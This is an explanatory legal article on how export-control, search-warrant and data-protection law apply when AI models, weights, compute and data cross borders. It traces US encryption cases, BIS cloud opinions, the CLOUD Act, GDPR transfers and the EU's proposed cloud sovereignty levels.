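# AI models and data across borders: the law of cloud hosting and open release

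## What is hosted, what is released, and which country's law applies

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it learns from examples during training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls and let people use the model over the internet, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. OpenAI, Anthropic and the other leading American developers keep the weights of their best models private, while leading Chinese developers publish many of theirs. According to the legal news site National Law Review, people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, more than a billion times by July 2026. Hosting a model and publishing its weights both send something across borders, as do renting out computing power and sharing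 training data.

A state may want to keep a capable model away from a foreign army, or from someone who would use it to design a pathogen or break into computers. It may also want to protect its residents' data, or to avoid depending on a supplier that another government can shut off. Its options depend on what has moved, where it has gone, and whether anyone can still take it back.

### What can cross a border

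Weights are files, and although a large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, anyone who has them can send them over a network or carry them on a disk. Source code is the programmer-readable instructions that a developer uses to train and run the model. Someone who obtains the code without the weights must pay for the training again. Training data are the texts, images or measurements from which the model learned. Some of these data, such as patients' records or the genetic sequences of viruses, matter in their own right, and anyone who has them can train a different model on them.

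When computing power crosses a border, the chips stay where they are. A customer in one country sends instructions to a data centre in another and gets back the results. Lawyers call renting only the chips infrastructure as a service, or IaaS. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank's brief on an American bill, distinguishes IaaS from managed platforms, where the provider supplies both the chips and ready-made training tools. A law that names only IaaS does not cover a customer who trains the same model on a managed platform.

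A model's answers take up the least space but may matter most. A few paragraphs of working instructions for a weapon can do harm even if the model's weights never leave the server. A customer can also collect answers in bulk to train a rival model.

### What the developer, the cloud provider and the model host control

A developer that keeps its model's weights private can read users' questions, refuse some of them, close accounts and quickly change the model. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these powers over the copies that other people run.

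A cloud provider owns the data centre and rents out the machines, often to the developer itself. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what such a provider can observe. The provider knows who pays and how heavily the chips are used, and from this it can probably distinguish training a large model from running a finished one and estimate how much computing each has used. It cannot tell what kind of data went into the training, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities, unless it reads the customer's code and data. It can easily close a customer's account, but it would need to inspect the customer's work to block one model and leave the rest of the account running. Heim and colleagues thought that "confidential computing", which lets a customer prove facts about its work without revealing the work, might later reduce these limits. They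 left open how well monitoring would work against customers who disguise what they are doing, and they warned that a developer could split its training among several providers.

Providers also protect the building, the hardware and the network, while customers are responsible for their own passwords and staff. According to the same paper, these defences are enough to stop opportunistic thieves but not expert attackers with money and patience. Weights can therefore leave a country through theft, without anyone having decided to send them.

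A model host, such as Hugging Face, the best known, is a website that stores published weights for download. A host can take down a file, ban an account or make visitors register first, but it can't control copies that people have already downloaded. *Unlocking the Weights*, a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, describes another kind of business, the managed inference provider, which runs someone else's published model on its own machines and sells access to it. The provider's customers are using a hosted model, and the provider can cut them off, even though the same weights are free to download elsewhere.

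### One model, three countries

Suppose that a company in country A develops a language model that is good at laboratory biology. The company has no data centre, so it rents servers in country B. An engineer in country C wants to use the model. She could do so in five ways, all of them ordinary.

The simplest arrangement is hosted access. A user in country C opens an account on the developer's website and sends a question to the developer's rented servers in country B, which return an answer. The weights stay in B during this exchange, but the developer copied them there earlier from country A. Even a model that its owner never releases may therefore have already crossed a border.

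She might instead rent several thousand chips from the data centre in B to train her own model, sending her code and data there and bringing the finished weights home to C. The developer in A has no part in this and may not know about it.

Or her employer signs a contract with the developer and receives a private copy of the weights to run on its own server in C, perhaps because company policy forbids sending laboratory results abroad. The developer knows which firm has the weights, but it may not know who the engineer is and can no longer see what she asks the model.

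If the developer has put the weights on a public model host, a user can download them and may not need an account. She can pass the files to a colleague, who can retrain the model to remove any refusals the developer built in.

Lastly, she may want a shared dataset, such as the laboratory measurements the developer used for training, which a university in A holds. If the university posts the data openly, her position is the same as with public download. If it uses controlled access, it gives the data only to people it has identified and approved, who usually have to promise not to share it.

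| Route | What moves across the border | Who can identify the user | Who can withdraw access afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Questions and answers; the weights stay on the server | The developer, from the account and payment | The developer, at once; the cloud provider too, by cutting off the developer |
| Rented compute | The customer's code and data one way, the finished weights the other | The cloud provider | The cloud provider, until the customer takes the weights away |
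| Private copy on a foreign server | The weights, to one recipient | The developer knows the firm; the firm knows its staff | Whoever runs the server; a developer that does not run it has only its contract and the courts |
| Public download | The weights, to anyone | Often nobody; the model host may have an account name or internet address | Nobody, once a copy is out; the host can only stop new downloads |
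| Shared dataset | The data | The data holder under controlled access; often nobody if the data are open | The data holder, for future access only, unless users work on its own computers |

A developer that sells a private copy of a model knows exactly who has it but can do very little to stop the buyer from using it.

### Export, deemed export and published material

Most of the terms used for these transfers come from American law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers them. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines an export as any shipment or transmission out of the United States, in whatever manner, which includes sending a file. A reexport is a transfer of the same item from one foreign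 country to another. An item can fall under the EAR without needing a licence. Other parts of the rules determine whether it needs one, based on the kind of item, the destination, the recipient and the use.

A deemed export happens without anything leaving the country. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign colleague, even on a screen, the EAR treat this as an export to that colleague's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports*, the rule does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, people with certain protected statuses, or fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Anyone who hands over a password knowing that it will give an unauthorised person access to controlled technology needs the same permission as for handing over the technology itself.

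Sending unclassified technology or software to a foreign server is not an export if end-to-end encryption of an adequate standard protects it, no third party has the means to decrypt it, and the owner does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. This exception suits a backup of a model's weights better than a working copy, since a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run them.

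In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) said that the EAR does not cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to its customer, although the provider may still not knowingly help with missiles or with chemical or biological weapons. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to people abroad who use software on an American server without downloading it, because no software leaves the country, though technology might. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), cloud services still did not count as exports in January 2026, when the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access. Five months later, the Commerce Department nonetheless sent an unpublished letter requiring licences before any foreigner could use two of Anthropic's hosted models.

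Public downloads fall under a different rule, eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, which treats unclassified technology or software as published, and so outside the EAR, when it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Public websites, open libraries and subscriptions that anyone may buy all qualify, so the material need not be free. Programmers tested the limits of this exclusion in the 1990s by putting encryption code online. BIS still controls, at least formally, some encryption software and any files that a machine tool or 3D printer can turn directly into a firearm, even when they are publicly available online.

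The test is awkward because it can leave a restricted release subject to the EAR while exempting the same data if they are posted for everyone. A university that releases a dataset only to approved applicants, and forbids them to share it, has restricted its further dissemination. On the plain wording, the data are not published, so they remain subject to the EAR unless another exclusion applies, such as the one for fundamental research.

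### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call any such model open source, but for software that term has a fairly settled meaning, which is that the public gets the source code under a standard licence with broad rights to use, change and redistribute it. The developer of an open-weight model may have published neither the training code nor the data. Outsiders can then run and modify the model but cannot rebuild it, and often cannot find out what data it was trained on.

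Licences also differ. As Cooley explains, developers increasingly write their own terms for open-weight models, which may limit commercial use, cap the volume of use, rule out certain purposes or forbid customers to train a competing model on the outputs. Other developers use standard licences. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, an open-source licence that allows almost any use. The engineer in C can download GLM-5.2 and build a product on it with few legal worries, but she may break a contract if she does the same with a model released under custom terms.

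The difference also matters in public law. The European Union's AI Act excuses providers of open-source general-purpose models from some duties to document the model and to inform companies that build on it. The Act sets its own definition of which licences qualify, and these providers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The American test for published material depends on whether people may share the material. A developer that lets anyone share the weights but forbids changes to them could therefore meet the American test but not the European one, which also requires freedom to modify the model. A licence that let anyone download the weights but barred them from sharing copies would be harder to fit under the American exclusion.

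### Which state can claim authority

The most familiar basis for applying a state's law is territory. A state may regulate what people do inside its borders and the things it finds there. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, a state may also regulate its own nationals wherever they are, conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect at home, and certain conduct by foreigners abroad that threatens its security. The fourth edition, excerpted for law students in H2O's *Territorial Principle*, again recognises territory and substantial effects. Claims over people and acts abroad used to be exceptional. In *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014), the International Law Commission, the United Nations body that works on codifying international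 law, attributes their spread partly to travel and the growing number of multinational companies.

When the engineer puts her question to the hosted model, country A has authority over the developer, which is its own company working on its own soil. Country B has authority over the servers and the firm that owns them. Country C has authority over the engineer because she lives there, and it can also base a claim on the foreign service's effects on its residents. If she uses the answer to break into a hospital's computers in country D, D can claim authority over her because the harm occurred there, though she has never visited. If she is a citizen of country E, E can claim authority over her as a national. An exchange of text lasting a few seconds can thus give five governments a basis for applying their law. The Restatement's next section limits such claims, but its list of grounds does not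 rank them.

The United States also relies on a ground that is not on the Institute's list, the origin of the item. BIS claims control over items of US origin wherever they are, so if A is the United States, the weights remain under American law after they reach B, and sending them on to C is a reexport. BIS also claims control over certain items made abroad with American technology or equipment, and over many foreign goods with enough controlled American content. For most destinations, enough means more than 25 per cent of the goods' value; for a few it means more than 10 per cent, and for some items any amount is enough.

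The last category could apply to the engineer who only rented chips. One provision covers the weights of advanced closed models produced at a foreign facility built around controlled American chips, wherever the weights are sent. It also covers versions fine-tuned later. If her model were large enough and she kept the weights private, she would hold an American-regulated item even if she had never dealt with an American. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule containing this provision, but, as National Law Review points out, it never removed the text.

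When countries' laws conflict, the person subject to them bears the risk. The EAR state that obeying a foreign law does not excuse a breach of American law, and that obeying the EAR does not excuse a breach of foreign law. If country A orders the developer to drop its customers in country C, and country B prohibits such a refusal, the developer cannot obey both A and B.

A country may also have legal authority that it cannot easily enforce. With hosted access, officials in A can order the developer to close the engineer's account, and she loses access to the model the same day. With rented compute, they can order a company at home to cut her off only if one of A's companies owns the data centre in B. Otherwise they must ask B's government for help. After a public download, A keeps its authority over the developer, but no order to the developer affects the copy on the engineer's disk. A would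 need C's police to cooperate, or would have to charge her with an offence and wait for her to travel.

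## 1991–2016: encryption code on the internet and the first rulings on cloud services

The American rules on published software and remote use predate large AI models and grew largely out of a dispute over encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department classed such software as a munition under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) and required a licence to send it abroad. The main concern was intelligence gathering. According to *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a ruling on these controls by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, a senior official testified that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets keep information from the United States.

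### The PGP investigation

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail. Zimmermann (2001) recalled in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* that he sent the first version to two friends on 5 June 1991 to put online. Allan Hoeltje posted it to Peacenet, an internet service accessible to political activists worldwide. Kelly Goen posted it to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, and to many dial-up bulletin boards around the United States. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only". Zimmermann thought this label would control where the network sent the file, but it was only advisory and had little effect.

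Volunteers from around the world helped Zimmermann improve PGP, and in September 1992 they released PGP 2.0 in about ten foreign languages. US Customs took an interest shortly afterwards. According to The Independent, the US attorney in San Francisco investigated Zimmermann from 1993. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) wrote that he was suspected of violating the Arms Export Control Act by allowing PGP to spread around the world. He had wanted it to spread, especially to places where people needed protection from their own governments, but he did not say so during the investigation because it would have helped prosecutors prove intent.

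Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet himself, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records. His lawyer, Dubois, argued in *Dubois' correspondence* that the government would have to show that Zimmermann had exported the program or conspired to export it, and that no law yet established whether posting something on the internet was an export.

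In January 1996 the prosecutors closed the case without charging anyone and declined to say why. In *News Release*, Dubois (1996) guessed that his client may not have broken the law. He also suggested that the government may not have wanted to risk a ruling that posting software on an American site is not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. He warned that exporting encryption was still illegal. William Keane, the prosecutor, gave newspapers a similar warning, quoted in *Zimmermann case is dropped* (McCullagh, 1996): "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export." The investigation had lasted about three years and produced no ruling on what Zimmermann's friends had done.

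### Why a book could leave the country and a disk could not

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of nonmilitary encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which brought them under the EAR. Under the new rules, "exporting" encryption software included putting it on a website that people abroad could reach, unless the publisher took adequate precautions to keep them out. The PGP case had left that question open. The EAR's existing exemption for publicly available software did not cover encryption software.

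The export rules did not cover printed source code, so a person could mail a book of encryption code to France without a licence but needed one to mail the same code on a floppy disk.

This distinction affected Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, in 1997. He had written some short encryption programs to show how computers work, and he wanted to post them on his website. According to the Sixth Circuit federal appeals court's decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Commerce Department officials told him that four of the five programs he submitted were subject to export controls. The first chapter of his textbook, which contained encryption code, could be exported in print without a licence, but the electronic version would need one if it included controlled software.

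Officials defended the controls by saying that their concern was what the code did on a computer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had recommended controlling encryption software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas it might also express. A printed program does nothing until someone types or scans it into a computer, but this takes little effort when the program is short. The government reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. MIT Press had already published PGP's source code as a book in 1995.

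Robert Morris Sr., a retired NSA official, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly concerned that PGP's source code would show many people how to write strong encryption software themselves. The exemption also did little to address this concern, because people could learn this just as well from a book.

### Bernstein's challenge to the licensing rules

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had devised an encryption method he called Snuffle. It was built around a one-way hash function, a mathematical operation that is easy to perform and very hard to reverse. The export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions. Bernstein thought this distinction was absurd, since a programmer could easily turn a hash function into encryption, and he wrote Snuffle partly to prove the point. He described the method in an academic paper, a program of fewer than four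 printed pages, and English instructions that followed the program step by step. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export any of them.

He sued in February 1995, in a case that began as *Bernstein v. Department of State*. A few months later the department said that its rules did not restrict the paper after all, though they still covered the code and the English instructions. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel held that source code was speech under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of expression. Later that year she ruled that the ITAR licensing rules were unconstitutional. The president had ordered the move to the Commerce Department only a few weeks before that second ruling (Northern District of California, 1997). Bernstein amended his complaint to challenge the new rules, and Patel struck those down too.

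In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit upheld her decision by two votes to one. The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a machine directly, without conveying anything to the user. The majority replied that programmers also write source code for people to read, and that a computer cannot run it until a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, known as object code. Cryptographers use source code to state their ideas exactly, much as mathematicians use equations. The judges also thought that the government's argument would reach too far, because computers would soon obey spoken commands and nobody would conclude that officials could require a licence for speaking.

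That made the licensing rules a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before publishing. American courts view such requirements with great suspicion and allow them only under strict procedural safeguards. The encryption rules had few of these safeguards. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, under no more specific standard. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but there was no deadline after a referral. An applicant who was refused a licence could not challenge the decision in court.

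The majority called its holding narrow and said that much software is surely not expressive. It gave no opinion on object code, because Snuffle did not involve any. Snuffle could not encrypt anything as submitted, since Bernstein had left out the hash function. The government also did not claim that publication would directly and immediately endanger national security, which is one of the few grounds on which American courts might accept a prior restraint. The ruling therefore offers little guidance on a ready-to-run program that the government can show to be dangerous.

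Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought the majority had treated an unusual use of encryption code as the typical one. Professors might exchange the code to discuss it, but most people wanted it to encrypt their messages. He therefore considered exporting it more like conduct than speech, and he thought the exemption for printed code showed that the government was not trying to suppress ideas. He would have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own academic work, without striking them down for everyone. Judge Myron Bright, who gave the majority its second vote, accepted that Nelson had a point about the code's function and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

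The ruling never took effect. The Department of Commerce announced that its controls remained in full force, and the government asked for a rehearing before a larger panel. The Ninth Circuit agreed in September 1999 and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Judge Patel.

Bernstein continued his suit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. The Department of Justice replied in 2002 that his remaining fears were speculation based on his own "literal" reading of the regulations. At a hearing that October, its lawyer promised that the government would not enforce several portions of the rules and said officials did not want researchers to send an e-mail whenever they changed an algorithm. Patel relied on these assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without deciding whether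 the relaxed rules were constitutional. She told Bernstein he could come back if the government threatened to enforce them against him. Accounts differ on the date and grounds of the dismissal. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* dates the ruling to July and says Bernstein lacked standing to sue. His own site, cr.yp.to, says the dispute was not ripe for decision, and McCullagh (2003) reported the dismissal in October.

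A legal blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accused the government of improving its rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down. Whether or not officials planned it, the changes left Bernstein with favourable rulings on rules that had been replaced, but no ruling on the new ones.

### Junger's narrower victory

The trial judge in Ohio ruled against Junger, holding that encryption source code was not expressive enough for First Amendment protection because the overwhelming majority of people who received it wanted it for what it did. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because it is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about programming. The judges compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but which musicians use to communicate.

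This did not mean that Junger could post his programs. The Sixth Circuit held that the code's function did not remove its protection but might justify regulating it. Under the court's test, a government that restricts this kind of speech must have an important interest at stake and must show that the harm is real and that the restriction will reduce it directly and materially. National security could satisfy the test, but the evidence in the case did not settle whether it did. Because the encryption rules had since changed, the appeals court told the trial judge to consider first whether Junger could still challenge them.

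After the *Bernstein* opinion was withdrawn, *Junger* became the leading American appeals decision on encryption code. A programmer can use it to argue against a ban on publishing source code, but may still lose. Neither court decided whether object code is speech, or how much evidence of danger would justify stopping its publication. Those questions also matter for model weights, which a computer uses directly and nobody reads as text. Lawyers began to argue about weights once developers started to publish them.

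### What the 2000 rule and section 734.7 require

The relaxation that interrupted both cases took effect in January 2000. It let people export encryption source code without a licence if the code was publicly available and they did not charge a licence fee or royalty on products that others made with it. They had to send the government a copy of the code or its internet address by the time it went online, and could do this by e-mail. Knowingly sending the code to an embargoed country was still an offence, but posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly sending it there.

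The government maintained its claim that posting encryption software online was an export. As the Sixth Circuit noted, the amended regulations kept that definition for any site that did not restrict foreign access, and most encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence. The exception for public source code was a permission that officials could in principle narrow again.

The exemption in section 734.7 of the EAR goes further for most other software and technology, because published material is not subject to the regulations at all. The material must be unclassified and available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, and it must not fall under the section's exceptions for some encryption software and firearm files. Posting a classified document online therefore does not exempt it. Unlimited distribution at a conference counts as publication if interested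 members of the public can generally attend.

The section also allows a scientist to send an unpublished manuscript, algorithm or computer-readable dataset to co-authors, journal editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, if she intends the information to become public once the journal accepts it.

These conditions do not depend on how capable the software is or who might download it. Outside the listed exceptions, a program that could help an attacker break into a power station meets them just as a calculator program does. The government can write a new exception for a particular kind of software, as it did for encryption, but until it does, a developer does not have to ask BIS before publishing.

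### Who exports when a foreign customer uses an American server

Under the 1996 rules, encryption software on an American website counted as exported if foreigners could download it. Cloud computing raised a different question, because a foreign customer could use a program on an American server without receiving a copy. BIS addressed this question in letters to companies that had asked for advice. BIS was still the only main American export agency to have issued formal guidance on the subject in 2013, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013).

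In its 2009 letter, BIS considered a provider whose customers stored data and ran programs on its machines. It decided that supplying computing power was not itself an export, then considered who exported the results when, for example, a customer in Brazil ran a calculation on an American server and downloaded the answer. The EAR define an exporter as a person in the United States who has the authority to decide on and control the sending of an item abroad. BIS reasoned that the provider was not the exporter, because the customer got the main benefit from the download. The customer could not be the exporter either, because it was outside the United States. The provider would be the exporter only if it was acting as the customer's agent.

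On a strict reading, then, there might be no exporter. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) took a simpler view, telling clients that the letters put the burden of compliance on the user, not the provider.

The provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. It was still barred from knowingly helping with certain weapons, and "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability. But the company that wrote to BIS had explained that it could not see what its customers were running, and a prohibition that depends on knowledge does little to restrain such a provider. The provider could also become an exporter by sending customers controlled software or technical manuals that were not publicly available.

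Another BIS rule let companies ship some computers abroad without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. In a cloud, a customer's work may run on any of a large group of machines, only some of which may have been exported on that condition. This made the condition impractical, so BIS decided that it did not apply where nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

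The second letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinions* lists under January 2011, concerned the provider's own staff. A foreign technician who maintains an American server may be able to see a customer's controlled data, which can amount to a deemed export. BIS concluded that the provider did not need a deemed export license because it was not the exporter of its customers' data. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found BIS's reasoning unconvincing and wrote that there was again "no clear victor". The letter settled the provider's position but did not address what a customer should do if a foreign technician looked at its files.

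By 2014 a company had asked BIS about offering software as a service, a now common arrangement in which customers use programs on the provider's server without downloading them. It wanted to know whether it needed a licence to let certain foreign governments use restricted encryption programs this way. BIS replied that there was no basis for requiring one, since the software stayed on the American server.

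The company could even send such software to a non-government operator in most foreign countries and run the service from there. BIS said that no reexport would take place if a foreign government used the service. A government that needed a licence to get a copy could therefore use the same program remotely without one. That result makes sense if the control is meant to stop people from copying or studying the software, but less sense if the danger lies in what the software can do for its user.

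According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), the 2014 letter let online software services grow quickly without companies having to treat every customer's visit as a possible export. The firm adds that all three letters answered particular questions from providers, and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

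### Storing an encrypted file abroad

A company could also export its own controlled files by storing them in the cloud. According to Hogan Lovells, another law firm, a user in the United States who saved a controlled file to a server abroad had exported it under the older rules, just as if the user had sent it by e-mail, even if nobody abroad intended to open it.

BIS changed this in June 2016 with section 734.18 of the EAR. Suppose a firm in Ohio wants to back up controlled but unclassified turbine drawings on a rented server in Ireland. Before uploading the drawings, the firm encrypts them on its own computer, using methods that meet a US government standard or are at least as effective, and it does not give the key to the Irish company that owns the server. The Irish company cannot read the drawings, and under the 2016 rule no export has taken place.

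If the firm later gives the key to an engineer in Dublin, it exports the drawings at that moment, although the file has not moved. It also exports them if it gives the key to an Irish citizen working in Ohio, unless she is, for example, an American permanent resident. A related provision, section 734.19, treats passwords and even a file's location as "access information" if someone needs them to access the contents. The rule would not apply if the firm deliberately stored the file on a server in an arms-embargoed country such as China.

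Latham & Watkins note that, under the rule, a business that backs up its unclassified e-mails abroad in this way may not need to check whether any of them contains controlled technology.

By the end of 2016, software companies could generally assume that anything they published openly was free of export control, and that a foreigner who used their software remotely had not received an export. Neither assumption was fully secure. The government could amend the regulations behind the first, since no court had finally decided how far the First Amendment required them. The second depended on the three letters in which BIS had advised individual companies about the facts they had described. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies across the industry relied on these letters, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026,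 when the Commerce Department treated access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export.

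## 2013–2026: data stored with foreign cloud providers

In its cloud letters, BIS looked at whether a copy of the software had left the United States. From December 2013, American courts faced the related question of whether a search warrant covers data that an American company stores in another country.

### The warrant for e-mails in Dublin

Federal prosecutors in New York investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for the contents of a Microsoft e-mail account. Microsoft gave them the account records it held in the United States but refused to produce the messages, which were on a server in Dublin. Microsoft chose the server based on the country a customer named when signing up, which it did not verify.

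The government argued that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the messages without leaving the United States. Microsoft replied that Congress had not made American warrants valid abroad, and that copying the messages would be a seizure in Ireland. A magistrate and a district judge sided with the government, but in 2016 the federal appeals court in New York ruled for Microsoft. It reasoned that the Stored Communications Act of 1986 protected users' privacy, which would be invaded where the messages were stored. Judge Gerard Lynch agreed with the result but thought it made little practical sense, since an American suspect could put his e-mails out of reach by claiming to live in Ireland. He urged Congress to change the law.

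Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court. The act, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data are inside or outside the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, the Supreme Court ruled in April that the act had made the case moot.

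The server's location therefore no longer protects the data, but Hemmings and colleagues (2020) point out in *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* that the Act does not define control. The Act can also reach European companies. The law blog Inside Privacy (2019) explains that American authorities can serve an order on a European provider's US subsidiary, which can cover data held by the parent if the subsidiary controls that data.

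The Act covers more than e-mail. If a developer stores a model's weights in Dublin with an American cloud company, a valid warrant could presumably require the company to hand them over. If the developer encrypts the files and keeps the only key, the company can't provide readable copies, though this again suits a backup better than a working copy.

### Article 48 and the provider with two orders

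The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply two months after the CLOUD Act became law. According to National Law Review's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on Data Requests from Third Country Authorities* (2024), Article 48 of the GDPR allows EU countries to recognise or enforce a demand for personal data from a foreign court or official only if the demand rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty under which police forces help each other.

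The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where national data protection authorities agree on how to interpret the GDPR, published the final *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* in 2025. Cooley's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 of the GDPR* describes a two-step test for a company in Europe that receives a foreign request for data. The company needs a legal basis for disclosing the data and one of the GDPR's grounds for sending data abroad, which do not include Article 48.

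Suppose an American cloud company's subsidiary in Frankfurt stores the chat logs of a German firm's AI assistant. Prosecutors in Seattle serve the parent with a warrant for one user's logs. If the parent controls the Frankfurt servers, the CLOUD Act requires it to produce the logs, and an American judge can hold it in contempt if it refuses. If the logs leave Frankfurt without a legal basis under the GDPR, the German data protection authority can impose a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of the group's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

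The company can ask the prosecutors to go through the German authorities under a treaty, which is slow. It can also ask the American judge to cancel the warrant. The CLOUD Act offers a special procedure for this only if disclosure would break the law of a country that has signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, and the customer is neither American nor living in the United States. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, and the EU began negotiating one in 2019. Without an agreement, the judge weighs the two countries' interests under older case law and may still enforce the warrant.

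### Sending personal data to the United States

Most personal data sent to the United States goes there through ordinary business, without a warrant. A Spanish employee who pastes a customer's complaint into a chatbot hosted in Virginia may be sending personal data abroad on her employer's behalf. The GDPR allows this if the European Commission has found that the destination protects personal data adequately. Otherwise, the employer usually needs safeguards, such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses, or must qualify for one of a few narrow exceptions.

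The Commission has approved three successive arrangements for data transfers to the United States. WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) recounts that the EU Court of Justice struck down the first two because of American surveillance practices, in cases that began with complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. In the second judgment, *Schrems II* (2020), the court found that American intelligence agencies could collect more data than was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent tribunal to complain to. It left the standard clauses in force, but because these contracts do not bind intelligence agencies, it required companies that use them to check whether the destination country's laws make their protections ineffective.

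President Biden responded in 2022 with an order that limited surveillance to what was necessary and proportionate and created a Data Protection Review Court inside the executive branch. On that basis the Commission approved the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. It covers American companies that sign up to its principles.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the approval. He argued that the new review court was not independent and that the agencies could still collect data in bulk without prior authorisation. EU Law Analysis (2025) notes that he also had to show that the decision affected him personally, because he had sued directly instead of through a national court. The General Court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. It accepted the safeguards for the review court's judges and held that review after collection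 could be enough.

National Law Review observed that the judgment appeared to rest on American law as it stood in July 2023. In January 2025, before the judgment, President Trump removed most members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, one of the bodies meant to check the safeguards. A court may properly judge a decision by the facts when it was made, but a judgment reached that way gives less assurance about the present.

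Latombe appealed on 31 October 2025, asking the Court of Justice to set the judgment aside and annul the approval itself (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025). The appeal appears to be still pending, and the framework remains in force. If he wins, European users of American hosted models would probably have to return to the standard clauses and assess American surveillance law for themselves.

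### The EU's proposed sovereignty levels

Some European governments would rather not depend on the outcome. The three largest American cloud companies hold about 70 per cent of the EU market and European providers hold 13 per cent, according to a European Parliament study cited in Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. The same article reports that a University of Cologne legal opinion, written for the German interior ministry, concluded that the CLOUD Act reaches data centres in the EU.

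On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act. Public bodies would have to assess each cloud contract and choose one of four levels of protection. According to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*, the first level mainly requires keeping data and equipment in the EU, which American providers with European data centres can do. At the second level, a foreign-controlled provider must also guarantee that the service will continue, that its home government cannot access customers' data, and that foreign sanctions and trade controls will not affect the service. The third requires European ownership and control, although the Commission could recognise some foreign providers, and the fourth allows no interference from outside the EU. The Commission expects about 70 per cent of government data to need only the first level, 20 per cent the second, 9 per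 cent the third and 1 per cent the fourth.

Even if an American company promises a European ministry that it will resist a warrant, it can't promise that it will never have to obey one. According to Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach". The second level also addresses the fear that a foreign government will order the provider to stop serving Europeans. Nine days after the proposal, the sudden suspension of a leading American AI model made this fear more concrete.

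The proposal is not yet law. On 11 November 2026 the European Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report, which Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) summarises. The negotiators warned that providers might choose whichever label was easiest to obtain, and asked for common standards with accredited auditors. Parliament still has to agree its position and negotiate with the member states, and the target for adoption is late 2027.

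### American and Chinese limits on outbound data

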